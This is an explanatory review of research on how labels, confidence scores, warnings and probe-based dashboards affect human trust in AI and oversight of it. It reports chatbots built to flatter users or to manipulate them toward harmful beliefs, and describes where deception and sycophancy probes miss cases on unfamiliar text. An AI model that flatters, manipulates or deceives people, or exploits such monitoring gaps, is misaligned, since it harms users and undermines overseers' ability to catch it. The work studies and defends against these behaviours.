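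The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), by the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, recommends this kind of training for police who use face recognition, so that they can interpret similarity scores. It also asks agencies to consider hiding the scores by default or showing candidates in no particular order, which suggests limited faith in training alone.

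The drone experiment partly tests this. Du and colleagues taught participants the definition of their measure and had them work through an example until they got it right, but those who learned about hit and correct rejection rates still did worst. Nobody told participants the base rate, so even someone who knew Bayes' rule had to estimate it from the trials. The result shows that knowing a definition isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether people who also had the base rate would have done better.

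Experiments suggest that irrelevant or misleading cues can sway experts. In one described by Stewart and Kukucka, fingerprint examiners who received database search results in random order spent longer on the top print and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. Another experiment found that misleading background information influenced experienced crime-scene investigators as much as students. Neither experiment tested score names, so they don't rule out a benefit from a precise one.

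Many people who use such scores have no training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that found only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. A score can also reach people who didn't run the search. In Dillon's case, the "93% match" went from a sergeant who handled face-recognition searches to an investigator in another department, and then to a judge who had only the written application.

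## Labels on the system rather than on the score

A person who receives a score second-hand, as the judge in Dillon's case did, may know little about it except that a computer produced it. A label on the whole system, such as "AI", "algorithm" or a warning, could therefore affect how people use its answers. Unlike a score, the label is the same for every answer, so it can't show which answers are wrong. In Li and Steyvers's model, it would mainly change baseline trust.

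### How confident an AI seems

People tend to attribute more confidence to a decision when they think a machine made it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), first circulated as *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, reports seven preregistered experiments. In most of them, participants watched a person and a machine, in random order, each make a series of choices, and rated how confident the agent had been in each choice from 0 to 100. The researchers used the same data or formulas to generate both agents' behaviour, so neither was more accurate or faster.

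| Experiment | People | Task | Label on the machine | Rating, machine | Rating, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Find a faint striped pattern | "Robot" | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 109 | Same, with fast, regular responses | "Robot" | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 56 | Same as 2, without pictures of the agents | "Computer algorithm" | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 59 | Pick the country with the larger or smaller population | "Computer algorithm" | 63.2 | 59.1 |
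| 6 | 60 | Name the emotion on a face | "Computer algorithm" | 69.9 | 70.3 |

Experiment 3 is the closest to a relabelling experiment because only the words describing the agent differed, and they changed the average rating by almost 9 points. In the first four experiments, participants also rated the machine 0.33 to 0.69 standard deviations more trustworthy and 0.63 to 0.83 standard deviations more competent. The gap in perceived confidence shrank as people watched the agents.

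The published intervals are probably too narrow. The statistical models allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others, but apparently not for the label affecting some people more than others. This matters most for the country task, where the interval for the label's effect runs from 0.2 to 5.2 points.

For emotions, the overall difference was close to zero. Participants rated whichever agent they watched second as about 4 points more confident. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people expected humans to be better at this task, then thought more highly of the algorithm after seeing other people make surprising choices. Alternatively, ratings may have risen throughout the experiment, as they did within each block.

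The last experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause the illusion. Fifty-seven people watched two algorithms, one of which was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, and participants rated their confidence at 58.9 for the formerly better algorithm and 55.1 for the other.

Beliefs about accuracy can therefore raise perceived confidence, but a 25-point difference in accuracy changed the ratings by less than 4 points. The word "algorithm" had changed them by more than twice as much. Either people expect algorithms to be far more accurate than humans at finding patterns, or the label leads them to make other assumptions, for example that machines don't hesitate.

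None of these experiments displayed a confidence score, so participants had to guess how confident the system was. Showing a score would reduce the guessing, though people might still read "70%" from an AI differently from "70%" from a colleague. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that stating a system's overall accuracy could prevent inflated impressions.

### Different words for the same system

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) compared ten terms that a designer might use for the machine that produced an answer. In the first study, 397 people each rated one term without being told what the system did. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 18% of the variation in how capable it seemed. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than "machine learning", "an algorithm"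 or "a decision support system".

This impression didn't carry over to specific tasks. The same participants compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. On a five-point scale, the average rating for every other term was within 0.14 points of the rating for "artificial intelligence", with a margin of error of about ±0.27. Langer and colleagues point out that the explicit comparison with humans may have made people treat every term as just "not a human".

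In the second study, 622 people read a short story about a decision at work. In one version, a system assigned a maintenance job to an employee called Chris, and in the other it evaluated Chris's phone calls with customers. The story called the system by one of six terms or said that a manager had made the decision. In the evaluation version, people thought the decision was fairer and trusted it more when the story said "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model" instead of "artificial intelligence". Of the six terms, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings when the system evaluated Chris's work and the worst when it assigned the work.

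A designer therefore couldn't pick one term that improves ratings everywhere. The reversal needs to be replicated, because only about 44 people saw each combination of term and task. Ratings of procedural justice, measured with a seven-item questionnaire, didn't differ reliably between terms, while the fairness and trust results each came from a single question.

Langer and colleagues also warn that the choice of term can change a study's conclusions. Lee had earlier found no reliable difference in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" that assigned work. Langer and colleagues found the same for "computer program" and "robot", but people trusted the system less than the manager when it was described with any of the other four terms, including "algorithm". Since both studies used that word, something other than wording must explain why their results for it differ, possibly chance.

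### Whether source labels change decisions

These ratings concerned an imaginary system whose advice nobody had to follow. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured what people did with advice. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise their guesses. The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, and the true weight was 164 pounds. Half read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and half read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm.

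The researchers measured the weight that people gave to the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final guess}-\text{first guess}}{\text{advice}-\text{first guess}}$$

A value of 0 means that a person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. At these averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 for the algorithm and 149 for the people. The difference of 0.15 has a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.25, calculated from the published standard deviations.

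This is good evidence that a label can change behaviour when the number and its origin stay the same. The change also improved people's guesses. People should usually give advice from one random stranger a weight of about 0.5, and they should give an average of 415 guesses more. Even under the "algorithm" label, they relied on the advice too little.

The preference for algorithmic advice held when people forecast the rank of songs in the charts and how attractive one person would find another, a more subjective judgement than naming an emotion. It weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result for attractiveness, those researchers expected people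 to prefer human advice.

Colombatto and Fleming's fifth experiment supports the same conclusion, but its figures are hard to interpret. Fifty-two people looked for the striped pattern, saw what another person or an algorithm had chosen, and could then change their answer. In the researchers' model, the odds of switching after a disagreement were about four times higher when the advice came from the algorithm. If the published averages are log odds, people switched in 87% of disagreements with the algorithm and 61% of those with the person. But the reported rate across all disagreements is only 29.5%.

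The 87% and 61% would fit better as the share of choices that people kept, which would reverse the finding. A reversal seems unlikely, because people who trusted an adviser more also took more of its advice, according to the paper. The size of the effect is uncertain until someone rechecks the public data.

On some tasks, people favour content with a human label. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it's traditional. Each participant saw either one of four labels on every comment or no label. People had in fact written all the comments with help from AI.

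| Label | Logic of fallacious comments (1 to 5) | Trust in the commenter (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, 3.84 on average. A fallacy therefore lowered a comment's rating by about 1.4 points when the comment had no label, but by only about half a point when the label said a human wrote it. People who saw either of the labels that put a human first also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less critically.

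The label "AI" made little difference compared with no label. That is odd, because readers of a news site would normally assume that people wrote the comments, so unlabelled comments should have done about as well as those labelled "human". The effect is also very large for a few words, so the experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on the result.

A larger study, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), found that labels had almost no effect on how persuasive arguments were. It showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points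 compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to +2.0), even though 95% of the people who saw it believed it.

This null result is more informative than the one from the relabelling experiment because the study was designed to detect a difference of 3 points, and the interval excludes one that large. The comparison with the "human expert" label is a little less clear. Relative to that label, the "AI" label lowered persuasion by 1.0 point, and by 1.8 points among people who believed the labels (interval −3.7 to +0.1). Older participants reacted more negatively to the "AI" label than to the human one.

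Gallegos et al. and Nahar et al. both used written arguments, so the kind of material can't by itself explain why their results differ. But Gallegos et al. measured how much people changed their minds about a policy, while Nahar et al. asked people to grade someone's reasoning, which may lead them to think about the author.

### Warnings above a flattering chatbot

An "AI" banner gives users little reason to doubt any particular answer. A warning can describe a specific fault, such as sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Some proposed laws would require warnings on chatbots.

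*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three banners. Its 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

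The basic banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Both warnings about flattery slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Moral trust, which covers qualities such as sincerity, fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the shorter warning and 0.16 with the longer one. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 with either. People who saw the warnings also said they were less likely to use the chatbot again, but they felt just as understood and cared for as people who saw no banner.

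After the conversation, participants rated whether they had been in the right and whether they should repair the damage, for example by apologising. None of the banners reliably made them less sure they had been in the right or more willing to make amends, the effects expected of a banner that protects people from flattery.

Before collecting the data, Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest improvement that would matter. An improvement of that size would move a typical person from the middle of the group without a banner to its 56th percentile. They would conclude that a banner made no meaningful improvement only if its 95% interval ended below 0.15, and that it worked only if the interval lay entirely above zero. Any other result would leave the question open. (This is a one-sided version of an equivalence test.)

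The table shows the result of each comparison under this rule. Positive numbers mean an improvement, so the signs for being in the right are the reverse of the published ones.

| Outcome | Banner | Improvement | 95% interval | Ends below 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sure of being right | Basic | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | Too close to tell after rounding |
| Less sure of being right | Flattery | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | No |
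| Less sure of being right | Flattery and harm | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | No |
| More willing to make amends | Basic | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | Yes |
| More willing to make amends | Flattery | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | No |
| More willing to make amends | Flattery and harm | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | Yes |

Only two of the six comparisons clearly meet the researchers' own standard for "no meaningful improvement". The shorter flattery warning doesn't meet it on either outcome. The paper's title says that warnings don't change the influence of sycophantic AI, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The experiment was also slightly too small to apply the standard reliably. With about 650 people in each group, a banner that had no effect would have met the standard in a given comparison only about three times in four.

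The flattery warnings also had similar effects on opinions and influence. They lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. They lowered people's belief that they were right by almost as much, 0.08 and 0.09, but these effects were not significant. Pooling the two warnings gives a reduction in this belief of about 0.085, with an interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.18. The results for making amends fit the title better, since one of the two warnings had an estimated effect of about zero.

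The experiment also had no group that talked to a non-flattering chatbot, so we can't tell how much the flattery changed people's views, or what share of that change an improvement of 0.15 would undo.

### Marking individual claims and replies

A banner applies to a whole conversation, but an interface can also mark the specific passages that deserve suspicion. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built such an interface for researchers who ask a language model about scientific papers. It splits the model's answer into separate claims and shows which claims the papers support, which have no support, and what the answer left out. Twenty-six people in research roles at NASA used it to edit a draft written by a language model, and edited another draft with an ordinary interface that only linked to sources.

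Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than without it (4.22). Reliance hardly differed. The researchers measured reliance by how closely the words in the edited version matched those in the draft, with a score of 1 meaning no changes. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it (p = 0.31).

With 26 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.57 standard deviations or more, measured on the gap between each person's two scores. Trust fell by 0.51 on that scale, so there was a fair chance that the study would miss an equally large fall in reliance.

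Counting edits is also an indirect way to measure reliance. A researcher who checked every claim and found no errors would change nothing, and would appear to have relied on the draft completely. Correcting a false claim also counts the same as any other edit of the same length. PaperTrail could have led people to check more but not to rewrite more.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that marks on individual replies can change beliefs considerably. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden goal that would harm the user, such as steering them towards risky investments. Half the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM then tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking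 on a tag highlighted the phrase, explained the tactic and named the hidden goal.

People's agreement with a harmful belief rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it. The difference was 12 points, or 0.50 standard deviations, with an interval from about 8 to 16 points. With DISARM, trust in the chatbot's good intentions was also lower, by 0.84 standard deviations, as were people's stated plans to act on its advice, by 0.52 standard deviations.

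Some of this may be specific to the experiment. Anyone who has just read that a chatbot is manipulating them can guess what answer the researchers expect. The tags were also unusually accurate, because the chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply and the interface took the tag from that plan. A real product would have to detect manipulation from the text. When Smith and colleagues tried this, two of them agreed only moderately about which tactics 100 replies contained, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more than expected by chance. If tags were often wrong, people could learn to ignore them.

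### Why opinions change more than behaviour

In the DISARM experiment, beliefs moved about 0.6 times as far as trust in the chatbot's intentions (0.50 compared with 0.84). The flattery warnings lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. If the same ratio applied, people's belief that they were right should have fallen by 0.07 to 0.11, and the estimates were 0.08 and 0.09. The two experiments measured different things, so the match may be a coincidence. But it suggests that the warnings may have had a weak effect on both people's opinion of the chatbot and their belief that they were right, and that the experiment was only large enough to detect the effect on their opinion of the chatbot.

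Changes in behaviour would be even harder to detect if people act only once their trust passes a threshold, as Rechkemmer and Yin suggested. Suppose half of users trust a system enough to follow its advice, and a banner lowers everyone's trust by 0.15 standard deviations. About 6 in 100 users would fall below the threshold and stop following the system's advice. Detecting a fall from 50% to 44% would take about 1,100 people in each group if each person made one decision.

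Ibrahim and colleagues offer psychological explanations instead. One is that a warning changes people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood, which none of the banners reduced. They cite earlier research in which flattery from other people still worked even when the listener knew it was insincere. This explanation is plausible for flattery, but it can't be a general rule about emotional influence, because labelling the DISARM chatbot's emotional tactics reduced their effect.

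Alternatively, people may accept a general warning but not think it applies to them. DISARM's stronger effect fits this idea, since its tags pointed to sentences in the user's own conversation. But DISARM also interrupted users, explained each tactic and revealed a harmful goal, and any of these could account for the difference. A direct test would put the same warning about flattery either in a banner or beside the replies that flattered the user.

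Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning could make people feel they understand how the system works, which might make them rely on it more. This explanation fits the evidence least well, because DISARM gave users the most detailed account of what the chatbot was doing, and those users were influenced least.

Checking and rewriting a technical draft is hard work, and participants in the PaperTrail study had a guideline of about 20 minutes per task. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface took attention away from editing, and that the interface may have made some people more suspicious and reassured others, so that the changes cancelled out. A person can also trust a draft less and still reasonably keep most of it if writing a better one would take too long. The students in the study by Jones and colleagues, who gave their chatbot low ratings but often adopted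 its answers, may likewise have had no better source.

Finally, a chatbot that defends a user's conduct gives reasons, which the user may find convincing even if they distrust the chatbot. Gallegos and colleagues similarly explain their null result by suggesting that factual, logical messages persuade people regardless of the source. A confidence score comes with no reasons to judge, so its effect should depend more on what people think of the system behind it. The closest case to a confidence score is the bare estimate of 163 pounds in the experiment by Logg and colleagues, where the label did change what people did.

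## Naming and testing scores in displays for human oversight

A reviewer who approves or blocks an AI system's answers may have little information except a number on the screen. The number can describe the answer, like most of the scores discussed so far, or the model's internal activity while it produced the answer. Measures of internal activity appeal to overseers because a model's own account of its reasoning is often unreliable, but they are harder to name because no everyday word describes exactly what they measure.

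### Dashboards built on probes

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one of these lists and estimates whether some property is present. A common kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}$$

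Here *x* is the list of numbers and *θ* is the list of weights. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on examples with and without the property.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an early display of this kind in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They used probes to look for signs of what an open chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B, had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The dashboard sat beside the chat and showed the top guess for each attribute with a percentage for its "confidence".

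The researchers trained the probes on conversations in which language models played the users. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on similar conversations not used in training. With 19 real users, their predictions of age, gender and education were 78% accurate after six turns. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

The dashboard could be wrong about the user and still correctly show how the chatbot is treating them. One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses while the dashboard showed his gender as female. "Female, confidence 90%" could therefore mean either that there is a 90% chance the user is a woman or that the chatbot is very probably treating the user as one.

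These two meanings need different tests. Chen, Wu and colleagues tested the first by comparing the guesses with what users said about themselves. They tested the second by altering the chatbot's internal numbers and checking whether its replies changed to suit the new attribute. The replies did so for 80% to 93% of questions when the researchers used the probes that read the attributes best, and for 93% to 100% when they used a separate set of probes trained for control. After one change, to low socioeconomic status, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had suggested some before.

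More recent probes are meant to detect behaviour that an overseer would want to catch. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reported on probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Users of their interface can paste in a conversation and get a score for every token. These scores don't go through the squeezing step, so they have no upper limit and look less like probabilities.

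For each behaviour, the table shows the probe that did best on unfamiliar text. The last two columns give the share of real cases that probe would flag at a cut-off that also flags 1% of harmless cases.

| Behaviour | AUROC, familiar text | AUROC, unfamiliar text | Cases flagged, familiar | Cases flagged, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.706 (role-play) | Too few examples | 7.8% |
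| High stakes | 0.993 | 0.774 (real conversations) | 86.2% | 5.1% |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) | 86.2% | 20.0% |

So a probe with a perfect AUROC on familiar text still missed more than nine in ten lies on role-play. Probes on larger models may do better. Bajwa and Poesio cite earlier work in which a similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.964 on the same role-play test. But even a very high AUROC wouldn't justify showing a score as a percentage, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

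### Names that describe what the designer hoped for

The deception probe was trained on pairs of identical true statements, cut off before the end. The model was told to be honest for one statement in each pair and deceptive for the other. The probe therefore learned to recognise when a model has been told to deceive. It also did well on a second test in which only the instructions differed (AUROC 0.974). It did badly on the role-play test, in which the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed.

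The sycophancy probe has a similar problem. A flattering reply repeats the user's false belief, but an honest reply also repeats the user's belief when it is true. Bajwa and Poesio included honest agreement in the training examples to discourage the probe from detecting only repetition. They didn't measure how well it distinguished flattery from honest agreement, and they warn that its scores may partly reflect repetition.

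In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his warning that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", and his suggestion to call the same code "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it understood something. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009), a review with the same title as McDermott's paper, describes them as naming what the programmer would like the program to do.

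Mitchell extends the criticism to tests of AI. Researchers named one benchmark after "reading comprehension". When programs beat the human score on such tests, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading.

"G0034: 0.9" would be useless on a reviewer's screen. McDermott's test is more useful before the screen is built, when a designer can ask whether the evidence for a probe would persuade anyone who didn't know its name. For the deception probe, the evidence supports a label like "resembles answers given under instructions to deceive". The label is clumsy, but reviewers can see from it that a lie nobody asked for may look different.

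### Converting readings to observed rates

Suppose a probe gives each of 1,000 answers a score of 0.9 and the screen shows "honesty 90%", but only 600 of the answers are honest. A reviewer who takes this as the chance that each answer is honest will expect 100 dishonest answers. If the reviewer accepts all 1,000, 400 of the accepted answers will be dishonest.

Whether they should have accepted the answers depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If accepting a dishonest answer is four times as harmful as rejecting an honest one, the ideal cut-off is 80%. Accepting everything then causes 400 × 4 = 1,600 units of harm and rejecting everything causes 600, so the false percentage leads reviewers to the worse choice. If the two errors are equally harmful, accepting is right at both 60% and 90%.

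A designer can correct the percentage without changing the probe. This requires a sample of answers like those the reviewers will see, with an independent check of whether each answer was honest. The designer groups the answers by their probe readings, calculates the percentage of honest answers in each group, and displays that percentage instead of the reading. The sample below is also invented.

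| Probe reading | Answers checked | Honest | Percentage to display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.50 to 0.85 | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Above 0.95 | 400 | 340 | 85% |

The 60% has a margin of error of about 3 points with 1,000 answers in a group, but the margin would be about 14 points with 50, so narrow groups need a large sample. The conversion improves calibration but doesn't help the probe separate honest answers from dishonest ones.

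The main difficulty is finding out which answers were honest. Checking the facts isn't enough, because an honest answer can be wrong if the model repeats a falsehood it has no evidence against. Researchers can instruct a model to lie so that they know which answers are lies, but the rates they observe will be for lies told under instruction.

The conversion can also fail when the questions change. Half of the 2,400 answers in the sample were honest. If the model moves to a kind of question on which 95% of its answers are honest, the displayed 60% will be far too low. As long as the probe responds to honest and dishonest answers as it did before, the designer can correct for this:

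$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Here *q* and *q′* are the old and new percentages to display, and *b* and *b′* are the old and new shares of honest answers. Odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, become 1.5 × 19 = 28.5, a probability of about 97%.

No such formula helps if the probe stops working. Suppose that in role-play only 30% of answers are honest, and the readings are unrelated to which ones are honest. Then only 30% of answers with a reading of 0.9 are honest, but the display still shows 60% and the formula gives 39%. Reviewers who accept 1,000 of these answers will make 700 false accepts. Bajwa and Poesio's role-play results are less extreme, since an AUROC of 0.706 is better than chance, but only checking new role-play answers can show what share are honest at each reading.

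A single conversion can also be wrong for some groups of users. In the study by Chen, Wu and colleagues, accuracy was about 64% overall, but about 59% for the 11 women and 71% for the 8 men. With so few people, the difference may not hold for users in general. Designers can limit these failures by regularly checking a random sample of new answers, and by leaving the number off for kinds of questions they have never checked.

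### Choosing what to show

A reasonable compromise between a generic name and a full description is a short, accurate name, such as "honesty estimate" for a converted reading, with the full definition a click away. The generic name "confidence" is short and can stay on the screen when engineers replace one probe with another, and the relabelling experiment found no large loss of accuracy from using a generic name. But a reviewer who sees "confidence: 60%" beside an answer will probably take it as the chance that the answer is correct, which a probe for deception doesn't measure. A full description such as "share of checked answers with similar readings that were honest" is too long to read hundreds of times a day.

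An accurate name is useful even if it doesn't change what reviewers decide. After a reviewer approves a harmful answer, an auditor may have only the log. If the log contains the probe's version and its raw reading under an accurate name, the auditor can work out how often answers with that reading were honest. If it contains only "honesty 90%", the reviewer's decision looks reasonable and the fault in the display is hard to find. Accurate names also help settle who is responsible, because a supplier that printed "honesty 90%" made a claim that someone can check. An expert who sees "probe reading" also knows to ask what data the probe was trained on.

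The argument about responsibility can also be used against reviewers. A supplier could give a score a carefully worded name, knowing that busy reviewers treat every percentage as the chance that the answer is fine, and then blame them when something goes wrong. An accurate name therefore does not justify displaying a misleading number.

He and colleagues found that people were most accurate with the product of two scores, though the differences were uncertain. A single combined score is quick to read and can be used to rank a long queue of answers. But it doesn't show which problem an answer has, and different problems call for different responses. A reviewer might ask a specialist to check a high-stakes answer, but should block a deceptive one. If a designer multiplies a stakes score by a deception score, an answer with 0.9 for stakes and 0.2 for deception gets 0.18, the same as an answer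 with 0.3 for stakes and 0.6 for deception.

Combining probabilities also requires knowing how the problems overlap. If an answer has a 90% chance of passing each of three checks, its chance of passing all three is 73% if the checks are independent, but can range from 70% to 90% if they are not. Separate scores avoid this calculation but produce more false alarms. Three independent probes that each flag 5% of harmless answers will together flag 14% of them. One option is to sort the queue by a combined score and show the separate ones when a reviewer opens an answer.

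Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared probabilities with explanations on two kinds of problem. Each group had 20 people, who answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy, visual puzzles | AI errors corrected, visual puzzles | Accuracy, law-school logic | AI errors corrected, law-school logic |
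|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a language model | 57% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |

The 57% is calculated from the published rates of agreement and correction. On the visual puzzles, no format was reliably better than showing the answer alone. The probabilities and explanations for these puzzles also came from different AI models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format. On the logic questions, where one model supplied both, explanations were clearly better. A reader can check a verbal argument step by step, but an explanation of a visual puzzle may be harder to compare with the picture.

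Even with the best explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. This is a particular concern when the reviewer is looking for deception, because a deceptive model could write a persuasive explanation. Probe readings and source documents that the reviewer can open don't depend on what the model writes.

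Hiding a calibrated score withholds useful information from reviewers who can't check an answer and have little else to go on. But the lower acceptance under a random score suggested that a score can change behaviour even when it carries no information. Some reviewers may also check less carefully because a score makes the answer look as if it has already been checked.

The system can also use the number without showing it. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next, and had otherwise used the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The whole gain would have come from accepting more right answers, because slightly fewer errors would have been corrected. This trade-off may be good for puzzles but bad for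 oversight, where missing a dishonest answer can be the more serious mistake. It is safer to use a hidden score to decide which answers get a second reviewer.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design such a system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

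- understand the system's capacities and limitations;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The article doesn't require a confidence score or specify a name for one. Labeling answers "Honesty 90%" when they are honest 60% of the time would be hard to reconcile with the duty to enable correct interpretation. The duty on automation bias is weaker because it concerns awareness, and people can know about a bias and still have it. In the experiments on warning banners, the warnings changed what people thought of a chatbot more clearly than they changed its influence, which would weaken a provider's argument that a banner is enough.

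Article 14 also focuses especially on risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists transparency, accuracy and record keeping among those requirements, so a misleading score could raise questions under several articles.

The Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement. It gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The amended wording in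 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* confirms that these dates cover the section of the Act that contains Article 14.

### A test protocol

A designer could test whether a name matters on a particular screen by crossing names with values, so that each name appears with each kind of number. The cells show what a reviewer would see for one answer with a probe reading of 0.9.

| Name on the screen | Raw reading | Observed rate | Random score |
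|---|---|---|---|
| "Honesty" | 90% | 60% | 20%, 30%, 60% or 85% |
| "Honest answers among those with similar readings" | 90% | 60% | 20%, 30%, 60% or 85% |

A seventh condition shows no score. The designer creates the random scores by shuffling the observed rates among the answers, so they keep the same distribution but carry no information about them. Comparing reviewers' results under random scores with those under no score shows the effect of seeing any number, while comparing them with results under the observed rates shows how much reviewers gain from the information.

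Crossing names with values also shows whether a name's effect depends on the value beside it. Reviewers might treat both names alike at 60% but trust "Honesty" more than the other name at 90%. Measuring this interaction as precisely as a single difference between names requires twice as many judgements in each condition. Some of these displays are deliberately false, so the experiment should use past answers whose honesty is already known, and its decisions should not affect anyone outside it.

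The designer should record false accepts and false rejects separately. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of making people more careful with a chatbot's advice, using 400 participants: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and hints in place of a direct answer. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally reduced useful reliance too, which a test that counted only false accepts would have missed. The disclaimer helped people rely on the right advice on logic questions but not when they estimated the number of beans in a jar, which is a reason to test several kinds of task.

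Bo and colleagues asked people to answer before and after seeing the advice, partly because crowdworkers who see the advice immediately may not engage with the task. But Spillner and colleagues found that committing to an answer first made people accept more wrong advice. The experiment should therefore have reviewers see the advice and answer in the same order as they do at work. Experimenters should also occasionally ask reviewers how likely an answer is to be honest, since a score's name can change beliefs without changing decisions.

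The participants should be the people who will do the reviewing, and they should work with the display for weeks, because a new name may hold their attention for only a day. Reviewers who learn how their decisions turned out may also come to discount an inflated score, whatever its name. Halfway through, the designer can switch to a kind of question on which the conversion fails and count the false accepts before reviewers stop trusting the number.

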